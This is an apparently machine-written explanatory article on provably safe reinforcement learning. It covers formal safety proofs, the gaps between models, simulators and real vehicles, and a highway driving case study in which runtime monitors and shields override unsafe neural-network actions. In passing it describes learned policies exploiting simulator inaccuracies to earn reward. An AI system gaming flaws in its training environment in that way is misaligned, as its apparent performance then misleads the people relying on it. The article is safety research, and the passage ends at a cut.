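# Consistency between formal models, simulators and deployed systems in provably safe machine learning

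## What does a safety proof say about a simulator and a real system?

Provably safe machine learning combines two ways of building a controller, the part of a machine that decides what it does next. One is learning from experience, which can handle situations nobody wrote a rule for. The other is formal verification, in which engineers describe the machine and its surroundings mathematically and prove that together they never reach a dangerous state. Much of the work concerns cars, aircraft, trains and robots, where software controls physical motion and a wrong decision can injure someone.

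The learning half is usually reinforcement learning. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes the algorithm as repeatedly choosing actions, observing the outcomes, and making an action more likely if its outcome was favourable and less likely if it was not. A numerical reward scores the outcomes. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions and is usually a neural network. A car's policy, for example, takes in distances and speeds and decides whether to brake, coast or accelerate. Training increases the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards counting for less, averaged over the runs that the policy might produce. A policy that crashes once in ten thousand runs can still have a high expected return, which is one reason to want a proof as well.

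Developers usually train a driving policy in a simulator before letting it drive a real car. A simulator is a program that computes how the car and its surroundings move, one small time step after another, and each run produces one behaviour. Simulators are cheap and repeatable. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes modern simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. After training, developers move the policy to the deployed system, which is the physical machine or running software on which it acts.

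A safety proof is about a formal model, not the simulator or the deployed system. The model is a mathematical description of the controller and its environment, precise enough to prove theorems about all the model's behaviours. All three may seem to represent the same car, for example, but different people often wrote them for different purposes.

### How a proof covers every run

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for proving properties of systems that mix program steps with differential equations. The theorem prover KeYmaera X implements it, and Platzer lists railway systems and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X among its applications.

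A dL model is typically a loop. In each round the controller picks an action. Then the environment, which control engineers call the plant, evolves for a while according to a differential equation, and the next round begins. A safety theorem about such a loop has the shape

$$\text{init} \rightarrow [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\ \text{safe}$$

The formula means that if "init" holds at the start, then "safe" holds after every run of the loop, however many rounds the run has. The square brackets stand for "after every run". A million simulated drives without a crash don't rule out a crash on the next one, but the formula covers every drive that is a run of the model.

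A proof about "every run" is strong because the model is nondeterministic, meaning that it allows several possible next behaviours without specifying which will occur. Platzer uses nondeterminism in two ways. Engineers do not know what the driver in front will do, so the model lets that driver do anything within stated limits. They may also deliberately leave their own controller's behaviour partly unspecified. An exact formula for acceleration based on gear, engine speed and passenger comfort would be very hard to reason about, so the model may permit either accelerating or braking.

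The control envelope is the set of actions that the proof allows in each state. A proof about an envelope covers every controller that stays inside it, including a neural network that nobody has trained yet, which is why the method suits reinforcement learning. As Fulton and Platzer (2018) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, verification establishes that a set of actions is safe but usually does not identify the most efficient one. The system can learn which of the safe actions to choose.

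A finite proof can cover infinitely many runs by using an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every round of the loop preserves. The prover has to check that "init" implies the invariant, that any round that starts inside the invariant ends inside it, and that the invariant implies "safe". It follows by induction that "safe" holds for drives of any length.

### A car on a line

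Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the logic with a deliberately cartoonish car. It sits at a positive position $p$ on a straight line and must never reach zero, where one may imagine a wall. The controller sets the velocity $v$ directly and with immediate effect, and it acts at least once every $T$ seconds. The model has two parts:

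$$\text{ctrl}:\quad v := *;\ ?(p + Tv > 0)$$

$$\text{plant}:\quad t := 0;\ \{p' = v,\ t' = 1\ \&\ t \le T\}$$

The asterisk lets $v$ take any value at all, and the question mark discards every run in which the test after it fails. Together they form the control envelope: any velocity will do, as long as $p + Tv$ is positive. The plant resets a clock $t$, moves the car at rate $v$, and forbids the motion to continue once the clock reaches $T$. The theorem is

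$$T > 0 \wedge p > 0 \rightarrow [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\ p > 0$$

and its invariant is just $T > 0 \wedge p > 0$.

The only step that needs thought is showing that one round preserves the invariant. After $s$ seconds of motion the car is at $p + sv$, and $s$ is at most $T$. If $v$ is zero or positive, the car has not moved towards the wall. If $v$ is negative, the car is closest to the wall after the longest wait the model permits, at $p + Tv$, which the test has already confirmed is positive. The proof does not depend on how the controller chose $v$.

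Suppose the car is 2 m from the wall and $T$ is 0.5 s, so the envelope allows every velocity above −4 m/s. If a policy chooses −3.9 m/s, the check gives 2 − 0.5 × 3.9 = 0.05, which is positive, so the action passes with a margin of 5 cm.

Suppose the computer on the real car is busy with other work and runs the controller only every 0.7 s. The car holds −3.9 m/s for that time and ends at 2 − 2.73 = −0.73 m, beyond the wall. It hits the wall after about 0.513 s, so a delay of about 13 milliseconds beyond the 0.5 s limit is enough to cause a crash. The proof contains no error, but with $T$ = 0.5 s the theorem covers only runs in which the controller acts at least every half second, so it doesn't apply to this drive. If the designers had put 0.7 s into the model, the envelope would have ended at about −2.86 m/s and excluded −3.9 m/s.

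The control period is the easiest assumption to spot, but the model contains others. If the period is exactly 0.5 s, the car arrives at 0.05 m and the controller commands it to stop, which always passes the check. The model assumes that this command takes effect immediately. If the motor takes 0.1 s to respond and the car continues at −3.9 m/s, it ends at −0.34 m. Similarly, if the position sensor reads 2 m when the true distance is 1.9 m, the same permitted velocity takes the car 5 cm past zero.

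Roboticists meet all of these in practice. Aljalbout and colleagues list motors that respond late although simulators treat them as instantaneous, messages that arrive late or get lost, and low-level control loops that run at one frequency in simulation and another on the hardware. Some of the causes they list are easy to overlook. A battery's voltage drops under load, which reduces the maximum torque the motors can deliver when the robot is working at its limit. Virtual walls and other safety mechanisms that engineers add only to the real robot also change its behaviour in ways the policy never encountered in training.

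### The "if" in every guarantee

A safety proof gives a conditional guarantee. The system stays safe if the theorem holds for the model, the system starts in a state that satisfies "init", and it then does only what the model allows. A theorem prover can check the first condition, but the other two are claims about the system itself, so more proofs within the model can't establish them.

A safety proof applies to a real system only if the model describes that system, as an example from Platzer shows. KeYmaera X can prove that a bouncing ball stays above the ground and below the height from which it fell. Renaming the input file from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx and repeating the proof does not make any car safer.

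His model is inaccurate even for balls, because it assumes, to keep the notation short, that a ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball does lose speed, so its motion is not a run of the model and the theorem does not cover it, although the ball does stay below its starting height. When a system violates a model's assumptions, the proof no longer gives a reason to believe that the system is safe, but the system may still be safe for reasons that nobody has proved. A model that allowed any loss of speed between none and all of it would come much closer to covering real balls, and the same conclusion would hold for it.

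The condition has an exact form. In 2014 Mitsch and Platzer, in *ModelPlex*, wrote $\gamma$ for the real system and $\alpha^*$ for the model's loop and required that the system reach at most the states that the model can reach:

$$\rho(\gamma) \subseteq \rho(\alpha^*)$$

where $\rho$ collects the pairs of start and end states that a system can connect. Fulton and Platzer state it for one step of a learning agent. An environment counts as accurately modelled if, whenever the controller's action is one that the model permits, the environment's response is one that the model's plant could have produced. Under that definition they prove that every state their learning algorithm visits is safe, during training as well as afterwards. The definition demands nothing about actions outside the envelope. The model of the toy car may be hopelessly wrong about what happens at −20 m/s, and that does no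 harm as long as the controller never commands −20 m/s from 2 m away.

Fulton and Platzer open their abstract by saying that verification gives high confidence, "but only if reality matches the verified model". They present their method as the first approach towards provably safe reinforcement learning, and they seem to have been the first to make this condition central to that field. Mitsch and Platzer had already written that a system that fits the model inherits its proved properties and that "otherwise, all bets are off", and *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) attaches the same condition to its proofs about robots. Smith (1985) made the point earlier about ordinary software in *The Limits of Correctness*, arguing at a symposium on unintentional nuclear war that correctness proofs for missile-warning programs would not rule out a catastrophe,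 because such a proof does not establish how the program relates to the world.

A mathematical proof can establish the inclusion between two formal models. In dL, the formula $\alpha \le \beta$ is true when every state that $\alpha$ can reach is one that $\beta$ can reach too. In that case $\alpha$ refines $\beta$ and inherits its safety. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses refinement to turn envelopes for self-driving cars into concrete controllers that keep the proved safety. It identifies two remaining questions, whether the model represents real driving and whether the implementation is faithful to the model. Refinement cannot be proved for the car itself, because $\alpha$ must be a formal model.

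### Which description should contain which

The inclusion has a direction, and the direction shows how the three descriptions ought to stand to one another. Let $M$ be the set of behaviours that the formal model allows, $S$ the set that the simulator can produce, and $R$ the set that the deployed system can produce, in each case while the controller takes permitted actions. Let $H$ be the hazardous part of $R$: the late control cycles, the hard braking of the car in front, the situations in which a careless action ends in a collision. The desired ordering is

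$$R \subseteq M, \qquad S \subseteq M, \qquad H \subseteq S$$

The formal model should allow every behaviour that the simulator and the deployed system can produce, and the simulator should reproduce the deployed system's dangerous behaviours.

Mitsch and Platzer note that every possible model deviates from the real world, but a safety proof can still apply to the real system if the model allows for the deviation. If the car's control period varies between 0.3 and 0.5 s, a model that allows any period up to $T$ = 0.5 s covers every case without describing the exact timing. The deviation must be bounded, because no guarantee is possible for a system that can differ from its model without limit. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) uses the same idea and treats a simulator as a mathematical model plus a bounded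 disturbance.

A more permissive model can force the system to behave more conservatively. A designer who sets $T$ to 10 s can be nearly certain that the real controller acts in time, but the envelope at 2 m then ends at −0.2 m/s, so the car has to move very slowly. A larger model may also make the proof harder. The designer therefore wants the smallest $M$ that still contains $R$, but has to find it without an exact description of $R$.

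When the deployed system does something outside the model, the proof does not apply. That is the drive with the 0.7 s period.

A simulator that departs from the formal model can produce crashes that would not happen on the road. Suppose the model and the real car both use a control interval of 0.5 s, but a configuration error makes the simulator call the controller every 0.7 s. The simulated car hits the wall at −3.9 m/s, a velocity that is safe on the road. A policy trained on such spurious crashes becomes needlessly cautious. Prebet and colleagues found spurious crashes with a different cause in a highway simulator, where some collisions vanished once the program computed the motion in finer time steps. But the 0.7 s interval might equally be correct and the model wrong, in which case the simulated crash is the only warning before a real one. A simulated failure that the theorem rules out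 proves that the simulator and the model disagree, but does not by itself show which is wrong.

The last inclusion fails when the simulator omits hazards that occur in the real system. For example, the simulator might call the controller every 0.4 s without exception, while the real car sometimes needs the full 0.5 s. Both the simulator and the car then lie inside the model. A policy trained without restrictions in this simulator may learn to choose −4.5 m/s from 2 m away, since the car still has 20 cm left when the controller next acts. On the road, in a slow cycle, the same choice puts the car at −0.25 m. The envelope excludes −4.5 m/s, so a mechanism that enforces it during operation would prevent the collision. But the policy has not learned to avoid the hazard, because it never encountered it in training, so the mechanism will have to overrule it repeatedly. *Physical AI* (2026) describes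 a closely related failing, called a distribution gap, in which training does not cover the starting states, objects and tasks that the robot meets.

### Two gaps, and what an average hides

Roboticists have long studied the difference between what a simulator does and what the deployed system does, which they call the sim-to-real gap or reality gap and which is here called the simulation-to-reality gap. Prebet and colleagues also describe a model-to-simulation gap, the difference between what the formal model assumes and what the simulator does. This second gap leads to unsafe policies when the simulator departs from the model's assumptions about the real world.

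The safety theorem requires $R \subseteq M$, meaning that the model $M$ contains everything the deployed system $R$ can do. A simulator could establish this indirectly if it contained everything the real system can do and the model contained everything the simulator can do. But no simulator is that complete, because friction, noise and sensor delays are too complex to reproduce in full. Good agreement between the model and the simulator therefore doesn't establish that the theorem applies to the deployed system.

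Measures of the reality gap do not close it either, because they usually answer a different question. Aljalbout and colleagues define the part that concerns motion as

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\big[\,d\big(P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,P_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

Here $P$ gives the distribution of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, $d$ measures how different two distributions are, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the states and actions that occur in reality. They distinguish this reality gap from the performance gap, the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in the simulator and in the real world. A policy that is robust to the differences between the two can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap, so they hold that successful transfer does not require an exact replica.

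Close average agreement between a simulator and a real system does not show that a safety proof applies to the system. Suppose a car's controller acts after 0.5 s in 99 rounds out of 100 and after 0.7 s in the remaining one. The mean period is 0.502 s, so a simulator with a fixed period of 0.5 s would match the car very well on average, but the theorem's condition fails in the 0.7 s round. The model with $T$ = 10 s matches the car poorly on any average, yet it covers all 100 rounds.

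Reinforcement learning makes rare and small differences matter more. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can do very well in simulation by exploiting modelling inaccuracies and corner cases of the simulator. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), a Google Research paper about simulators learned from data, calls it inevitable that the algorithm will find and exploit the tiniest inaccuracies. That is a strong claim to make in an introduction, but the toy car shows the mechanism. At 2 m from the wall, a controller that picked velocities at random between −4 and 4 m/s would choose one below −3.9 m/s about one time in eighty, and at those velocities a delay of 13 milliseconds makes the car hit the wall. A policy rewarded for approaching the wall quickly, in a simulator whose period is exactly 0.5 s, will learn to choose those velocities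 consistently. The proved envelope does not prevent this, because with $T$ = 0.5 s it permits those velocities too.

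## Why did driving networks that did well in simulation fail verification?

In 2025, ABZ, a conference on mathematical methods for designing software, gave its participants a case study in keeping a self-driving car from colliding on a simulated highway. It came with a written specification, the driving simulator highway-env, and several neural networks already trained in it. Prebet and colleagues, whose toy car was the example above, proved a formal model of the specification safe. They then checked whether networks trained in the simulator satisfied the condition the proof depends on.

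Two networks each drove 1,000 simulated test runs without a crash. A verification program then found, for each network, more than ten thousand regions of the state space in which the network chose an action that the proof does not allow. Much of the explanation is that the simulator departed from the specification in several ways. Some of its behaviours fell outside the formal model, and it hardly ever produced some of the dangerous behaviours that the specification permits.

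### The proof about two cars

The model contains two cars in one lane. The front car may accelerate or brake at any rate within its physical limits, and may change that rate between the rear car's decisions. The rear car, which the network will control, decides at least once every $T$ seconds. Its braking deceleration may be anything from a guaranteed minimum, $b$, to a maximum, $B$. The proof therefore has to work for a rear car that brakes at only $b$ behind a front car that brakes at $B$.

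A car that brakes steadily at $b$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/2b$ before it stops. Let $x_e$ and $v_e$ be the position and speed of the rear car, $x_o$ and $v_o$ those of the front car, and $L$ the smallest distance between the two positions that does not count as a collision. The rear car can still avoid a crash, whatever the front car does, if

$$x_e + \frac{v_e^2}{2b} + L < x_o + \frac{v_o^2}{2B}$$

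and the cars are at least $L$ apart now. The inequality means that the rear car's stopping point lies more than $L$ behind the front car's. Nothing in between needs checking. In the worst case the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear one, so the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped.

Braking at $b$ or harder preserves this inequality, so a car that satisfies it can always brake. Any other action needs a look ahead, because the car can't change its mind for up to $T$ seconds. If it holds acceleration $a$ for that time, it covers $d = v_eT + aT^2/2$ and reaches speed $v_e + aT$. Stopping from that speed takes $(v_e + aT)^2/2b$, which works out as $v_e^2/2b + (a/b)d$. The action is safe if

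$$x_e + \frac{v_e^2}{2b} + \Big(1 + \frac{a}{b}\Big)\Big(v_eT + \frac{aT^2}{2}\Big) + L < x_o + \frac{v_o^2}{2B}$$

A separate case covers gentle braking that brings the car to a halt within the period.

Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, the rear car decides once a second, $b$ is 5 m/s², $B$ is 8 m/s², and full throttle gives 5 m/s². The front car can stop in 56.25 m and the rear car needs 90 m. The gap on top of $L$ must therefore be more than 33.75 m for the rear car to be in a safe state, more than 63.75 m for it to hold its speed for another second, and more than 98.75 m for it to accelerate. Between 33.75 m and 63.75 m, the proof permits only braking.

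Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a car that follows this rule, and brakes whenever another action would violate it, never collides with the car in front, however long the drive lasts. They also proved the mirror case, in which the controlled car is in front and must accelerate away from a car approaching from behind. Each machine proof took less than two minutes. They tested neural networks only on the first case.

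### Turning the proof into a test of the network

A neural network does not apply this rule explicitly. It takes in the positions and speeds of the cars it can observe and outputs three numbers, one each for braking, idling and accelerating. The car takes the action with the largest number, choosing the slower action in a tie.

To connect the two, the authors wrote a second controller model with three outputs in place of an acceleration and proved that it refines the first, in the sense introduced above. From the new model they derived a formula over inputs and outputs alone. In every state that satisfies the invariant, one of the following must hold:

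- braking has the largest output;
- idling has the largest output, and the gap is large enough for $a = 0$;
- accelerating has the largest output, and the gap is large enough for full throttle.

Braking passes without any condition, so a network can fail only by idling or accelerating where the gap is too small.

A program called NCubeV then searches all the states inside the invariant for any where the network violates the formula. If it finds none, the theorem applies to the network itself for drives of any length, and the car needs no safety check while driving. If it finds some, NCubeV can list all of them as regions of the state space, each with a representative state where a simulation can start.

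The test checks only which action the network chooses. It relies on the software around the network to turn "brake" into a deceleration of at least $b$, which did not happen for the networks that came with the case study.

### A brake that could speed the car up

According to the specification, the slower action decelerates the car and the faster action accelerates it, up to the speed limit. The supplied networks used a different setting of highway-env, called DiscreteMetaAction. Under this setting an action moves a reference speed $v_r$ one step down or up a scale of 0, 5, 10 and so on to 40. A low-level proportional controller then steers the car's speed towards the reference, with an acceleration proportional to the difference:

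$$a = k\,(v_r - v)$$

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the reference speed is 20 m/s. The network outputs "brake", which lowers the reference to 15 m/s. That is still above the car's speed, so the controller accelerates the car to 15 m/s. With brakes that deliver 5 m/s², its stopping distance grows from 10 m to 22.5 m. Similarly, if the car is travelling at 30 m/s and "faster" raises the reference from 15 to 20 m/s, the car slows down.

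Even where the brake command slows the car, it may not slow it enough for the proof, which relies on a deceleration of at least $b$ every time the car brakes. With a reference speed of 15 m/s, a proportional controller brakes only one-fifteenth as hard at 16 m/s as at 30 m/s.

This simulator's behaviour lay outside the formal model. The model's safety argument relies on braking always working, but the simulator's brake command sometimes brought the car closer to a crash. Prebet and colleagues found the discrepancy by analysing the supplied agents by hand, and concluded that their guarantees applied to the written specification but not to the simulator as configured. NCubeV could not have found the discrepancy because it does not analyse what the simulator does with the network's choice, so a network that braked in every dangerous state would have passed verification and might still have crashed.

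They took the specification as the standard, switched highway-env to its DiscreteAction setting, which sets the acceleration directly to full braking, zero or full throttle, and trained new networks with the supplied scripts. This setting is also easy to misconfigure. It takes a pair of numbers, the lowest and highest acceleration. If the user passes a list of the three desired accelerations instead, the program raises no error and spaces the actions evenly between the first two entries. A list of −5, 0 and 5 would produce a car that can brake hard, brake gently or coast, but never accelerate.

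### Thousands of counterexamples after a clean test

The first retrained network had two hidden layers of 256 units. In 1,000 runs in the default simulation, it never crashed and earned an average reward of 17.63.

Prebet and colleagues checked the network in the simplest setting, with one car ahead. After 3.6 hours, NCubeV had listed 14,917 counterexample regions, which contain states where the network takes an action that would be unsafe if the front car behaved in the worst possible way. These actions don't always lead to a crash, because the front car may never brake, or the network may brake a second later and still avoid a collision. To find out which failures led to collisions, they ran simulations from representative states in these regions. They found 538 crashes with the default front car and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented all 538 crashes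 with the default front car.

The search showed that the 1,000 clean runs had missed a class of avoidable collisions in the same simulator. It did not measure a crash rate. The authors were looking for crashes and started from states in which they already knew that the network misbehaved, so dividing 538 by 14,917 does not show how often the network would crash on a drive. The number of regions does not measure danger either, because regions can differ greatly in size.

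### What the simulator left out

According to Prebet and colleagues, the network had not learned to brake in time because of three properties of the training environment.

One mismatch is that the specification guarantees only the minimum deceleration, while the simulator always gave the car the maximum. With the round numbers from before, a car that approaches an obstacle at 30 m/s and begins to brake 60 m away stops with 3.75 m to spare at 8 m/s². At 5 m/s² it needs 90 m and hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s. The same problem arises when both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and one follows the other. The rear car would need a gap of just over 30 m if it could always brake at 8 m/s², but it needs 63.75 m if only 5 m/s² is guaranteed. Training with full braking power does not teach a network to keep the extra distance.

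The front cars also drove too gently. highway-env controls them with the Intelligent Driver Model, which physicists developed to explain traffic congestion. Reproducing how drivers follow one another and how jams form requires little sudden hard braking, and the front cars rarely braked that way in the simulator. The specification allows them to brake at the maximum rate at any moment, and the formal model includes that case because the proof must hold for it.

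The third property is where the runs begin. The simulator seems to start them in only a small part of the states that the specification allows. The paper presents this as a conjecture based on the verifier's results, but the evidence is fairly direct. Many of the counterexamples are allowed starting states that lead to a crash in the default simulation, yet 1,000 ordinary runs had produced no crashes.

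The formal model permits full braking power, mild front cars and easy starting states, so none of the three takes the simulator outside it. The simulator failed because it left out harder cases that the model also permits, like the simulator in the earlier example that never produced a slow control cycle. If the car ahead almost never brakes hard, the network loses almost no reward by being unable to handle it, but it loses reward on every run if it has to drive slower to keep a long distance. Prebet and colleagues regard this as another instance of a known pattern, in which learning agents fail to learn worst cases that are rare in training.

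A further experiment measured how much the omissions mattered. In the modified simulator, the front car made emergency stops and the network's car could brake only at the guaranteed minimum. The 1,000 sampled starting states were all inside the invariant, where timely braking provably avoids a collision. The network, which had never crashed in the default simulation, crashed in 996 of the 1,000 runs. This rate doesn't estimate how often the network would crash in ordinary traffic, because the front car always did the worst thing in this test.

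The runs were repeated with each of two safeguards derived from the proof. A runtime monitor replaces a forbidden action with braking, while a shield removes forbidden actions before the network chooses. Neither version crashed in any of the 1,000 runs.

| | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default simulation: average reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Default simulation: crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
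| Braking front car: average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Braking front car: crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

The shield did not reduce the network's reward in ordinary traffic. The monitor reduced it slightly, perhaps because it always substitutes braking, while the shield may leave idling available. The car idled in 6.3% of time steps with the shield and never with the monitor.

The zeros are strong evidence that the proved condition identifies the dangerous decisions, but they are test results, not consequences of the theorem. A shield of this type normally also checks that each observed change of state is one the model allows. In early experiments the simulator diverged from the model so much that this check would have switched the shield off in most of the state space. The authors relaxed it to check only that the current state lies inside the invariant. They also had to loosen the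 invariant's speed limits, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds below zero or above the maximum. The slides of Prebet and colleagues describe shielded actions as provably safe, but that holds only in an environment that behaves like the model, and the simulator did not always do so.

### Training on the worst case

Prebet and colleagues trained a second network with more of the hard cases that the simulator might have left out. They started 80% of training runs inside the invariant. In every control round, each car ahead had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop, which it then completed. At that rate, a car has about an 80% chance of braking hard within ten rounds. They allowed up to 40,000 training steps, compared with 20,000 in the supplied script, and kept the best version, which appeared after 22,000. They also made the task easier by fixing the minimum and maximum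 deceleration at the same value, 5 m/s², which removed uncertainty about the brakes. The network was much smaller, with two layers of 16 units, because verification time grows exponentially with a network's size.

The training seemed to work. In 1,000 runs with emergency braking by the front car, the second network never crashed and earned an average reward of 16.08, close to what the first network earned only with a safeguard.

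This network still failed verification. This time NCubeV checked the full specification, with two to five cars on the road, and after 1.9 hours it had listed 11,059 counterexample regions. Simulations from the representative states produced 4,852 crashes with the default front cars and 8,713 with braking front cars.

Those counts are higher than the first network's, but they do not show that the second network drove worse. The two verifications differ in the number of cars, the assumption about the brakes and the size of the network, and the simulated crashes again come from a deliberate search. The test with the braking front car is a better comparison, and in that test the second network clearly did better than the first.

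A network with thousands of known crashes passed 1,000 tests designed to provoke them, partly because of the number of tests. Completing 1,000 runs without a crash shows, with 95% confidence, only that the crash rate is below about 0.3% for starting states drawn in the same way. The way the starting states were drawn matters more. The authors had the simulator generate them and discarded those outside the invariant, using fewer cars on the road so that enough would remain. This filter removes starts where a crash is unavoidable, but it can't add any that the simulator never generates. The authors suspect that the simulator draws from a small part of the allowed states, in which case the tests did too. NCubeV doesn't have this limit, because it checks every state that the specification allows.

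The study trained one network of each kind, so its results don't show how much worst-case training helps in general, or whether a longer run with more varied starts would have produced a network that passes. It firmly concludes that highway-env, as it stands, is not a reliable basis for training safe driving networks, and the results support this for the single-lane task tested. Some of the causes are settings or scripts that a user can change, but changing several of them in the study did not produce a network that passed.

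### Crashes that depend on the time step

To check whether braking would have prevented the second network's crashes, the authors replayed each run with the network's car making an emergency stop from the beginning. The car still crashed in 181 of the default cases and 40 of the cases with a braking front car. The theorem rules out such crashes for runs that start inside the invariant, as all of these did.

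The cause was arithmetic. In the formal model the cars move continuously, whereas highway-env advances them in steps of some length $h$ by Euler's method, the simplest way of doing this. One common form moves the car through each step at the speed it had at the start of the step and then updates the speed. A braking car is slower at the end of a step than at the start, so the method moves it too far. From speed $v$, with deceleration $b$, the car stops after $n = v/(bh)$ steps, and the total distance is

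$$h\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(v - kbh) = \frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{vh}{2}$$

The first term is the true stopping distance and the second is the error. Each step adds $bh^2/2$ to the error, and there are $v/(bh)$ steps, so the deceleration cancels out. At 30 m/s with ten steps a second, the simulated car travels 1.5 m too far, and with brakes of 5 m/s² it stops after 91.5 m instead of 90 m. With a hundred steps a second, the error falls to 15 cm.

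A car that would really stop half a metre short of a stationary obstacle therefore hits it in the coarse simulation. Prebet and colleagues call such events Euler crashes. In their example, the same situation is run at 10 and at 100 steps a second, and the collision occurs only at 10. If both cars brake to a halt, the errors partly cancel, leaving the gap wrong by $(v_e - v_o)h/2$. The simulation then underestimates the gap when the rear car starts out faster. When the front car starts out faster, it overestimates the gap and can miss a real collision.

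The error does not explain the network's crashes. The 181 cases are under 4% of the 4,852 default crashes, and the 40 are under half a percent of the 8,713. Refining the time step removed the crash under emergency braking, but in almost all cases the network still crashed under its own control. In those cases, braking would have stopped the car in time.

### Did other teams meet the same problems?

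The conference proceedings, *Rigorous State-Based Methods* (Leuschel and Ishikawa, 2025), contain five papers on the case study, and they use the highway for different purposes. *On the road again safely* (2025) analyses how robust the driving agent's behaviour is to perturbations. It uses statistical model checking, which estimates from sampled runs how likely a property is to hold. Its abstract also covers validating learned agents in the highway environment and mentions no conflict between specification and simulator.

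The closest comparison is with Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*. They left the supplied networks unchanged and added an enforcer, a program that observes the road and overrides the network's action when the car ahead is too close. It calculates the safe distance with the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula, which the case study recommends. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at full throttle until its next decision, and in that case it gives the same distance as the inequality Prebet and colleagues proved.

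In 400 runs without the enforcer, the supplied networks crashed 210 times. Adversarial networks, which the case study's designers had rewarded for collisions, caused 200 of these crashes. In 800 runs with the enforcer, there was one crash.

Bombarda and colleagues found differences between the specification and the simulator by reading the code and by experiment. Most of them concern what the car can observe. The simulator shows the network at most four cars ahead, up to 200 m away. The safe distance can exceed 200 m even if the car reacts almost instantly, because at 40 m/s a car that brakes at less than 4 m/s² needs more than 200 m to stop. The four-car limit caused the only crash under enforcement, which happened on a three-lane road with one decision a second. Cars in the other lanes filled all four places, so the nearest car in the controlled car's own lane became visible only during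 an overtaking manoeuvre. When the team doubled the rate of decisions, the crash did not recur.

They do not report the problem with the reference speed, although their enforcer brakes by using the simulator's "slower" action. This may be because the enforcer repeats its command. If the car is doing 10 m/s with a reference of 20, the first command to slow down lowers the reference to 15, the second to 10 and the third to 5, so the car does eventually brake. At one decision a second, this delays braking by two seconds. A large safe distance can allow for that delay, at least while the cars in front rarely brake hard.

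Bombarda and colleagues' formal verification could not have exposed the problem either. They used a model checker, a program that searches all the states of a model, to prove that the enforcer outputs the slower action whenever the gap is at or below the safe distance. The proof covers only which command the enforcer outputs, so it holds even if that command speeds the car up.

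## How closely must a model match a system for a proof to carry over?

The highway proofs were correct, but they did not apply to the simulator as supplied because its brake command did something the model ruled out. How closely a model must match a system depends on the property being proved. Control theorists and computer scientists have defined several degrees of agreement, called conformance relations, and each lets a different set of properties carry over from the model to the system.

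A small average error is not enough for a proof to carry over, as the example of the car with an occasional late control cycle showed. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, make the same point about models that engineers fit to measurements. Suppose a car's brakes slow it at 5 to 7 m/s², depending on how hot they are, and the fitted model uses the mean, 6 m/s². The modelled car stops from 30 m/s in 75 m, so a proof that it stops within 80 m is correct, but the real car needs 90 m when its brakes are hot. More measurements would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the mean more precise.

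The remedy is to add the possible deviations to the fitted model, so that the deceleration may take any value from 5 to 7 m/s². Lützow and colleagues call these additions uncertainty sets. The sets must cover everything the system does, but should be no larger than necessary.

### Reachset, trace and simulation conformance

Lützow and colleagues define three relations between a target system $S_T$ and a model $S_M$. The target can be a physical machine or a simulator. At step $k$, the target has a state $x_k$ and an output $y_k$, which sensors measure. A test case $m$ fixes a planned starting state and sequence of inputs. Runs of the same test case can differ because the true starting state and inputs deviate slightly from the plan and disturbances act on the system.

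Reachset conformance compares the outputs one step at a time. If $\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S)$ is the set of outputs that $S$ can have at step $k$, the relation requires

$$\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S_T) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S_M) \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } m$$

If a model is reachset conformant, the system cannot reach any output at a given step that the model cannot reach at that step. Many safety proofs need only this property. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reduces safety verification to checking that the reachable sets do not overlap the unsafe ones. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), reachset conformance is necessary and sufficient for transferring such safety properties.

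Trace conformance compares whole sequences of outputs, called traces. With $\mathcal{T}_y^{(m)}(S)$ for the set of traces that $S$ can produce, it requires

$$\mathcal{T}_y^{(m)}(S_T) \subseteq \mathcal{T}_y^{(m)}(S_M) \quad \text{for every } m$$

Simulation conformance requires the same of the joint traces, which record the next state and the output together at each step:

$$\mathcal{T}_z^{(m)}(S_T) \subseteq \mathcal{T}_z^{(m)}(S_M), \qquad z_k = (x_{k+1},\, y_k)$$

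"Simulation" here is a mathematical term for one system reproducing the steps of another and has nothing to do with simulators.

| Relation | What the model must reproduce | What carries over to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset | each output, step by step | outputs that cannot occur |
| Trace | each whole sequence of outputs | also temporal properties of outputs |
| Simulation | each sequence of states and outputs | also properties of states |

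A temporal property concerns the order of events, for example that the car slows down within a second of the brake light coming on. Engineers write such properties in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences.

### The pendulum that cannot change sides

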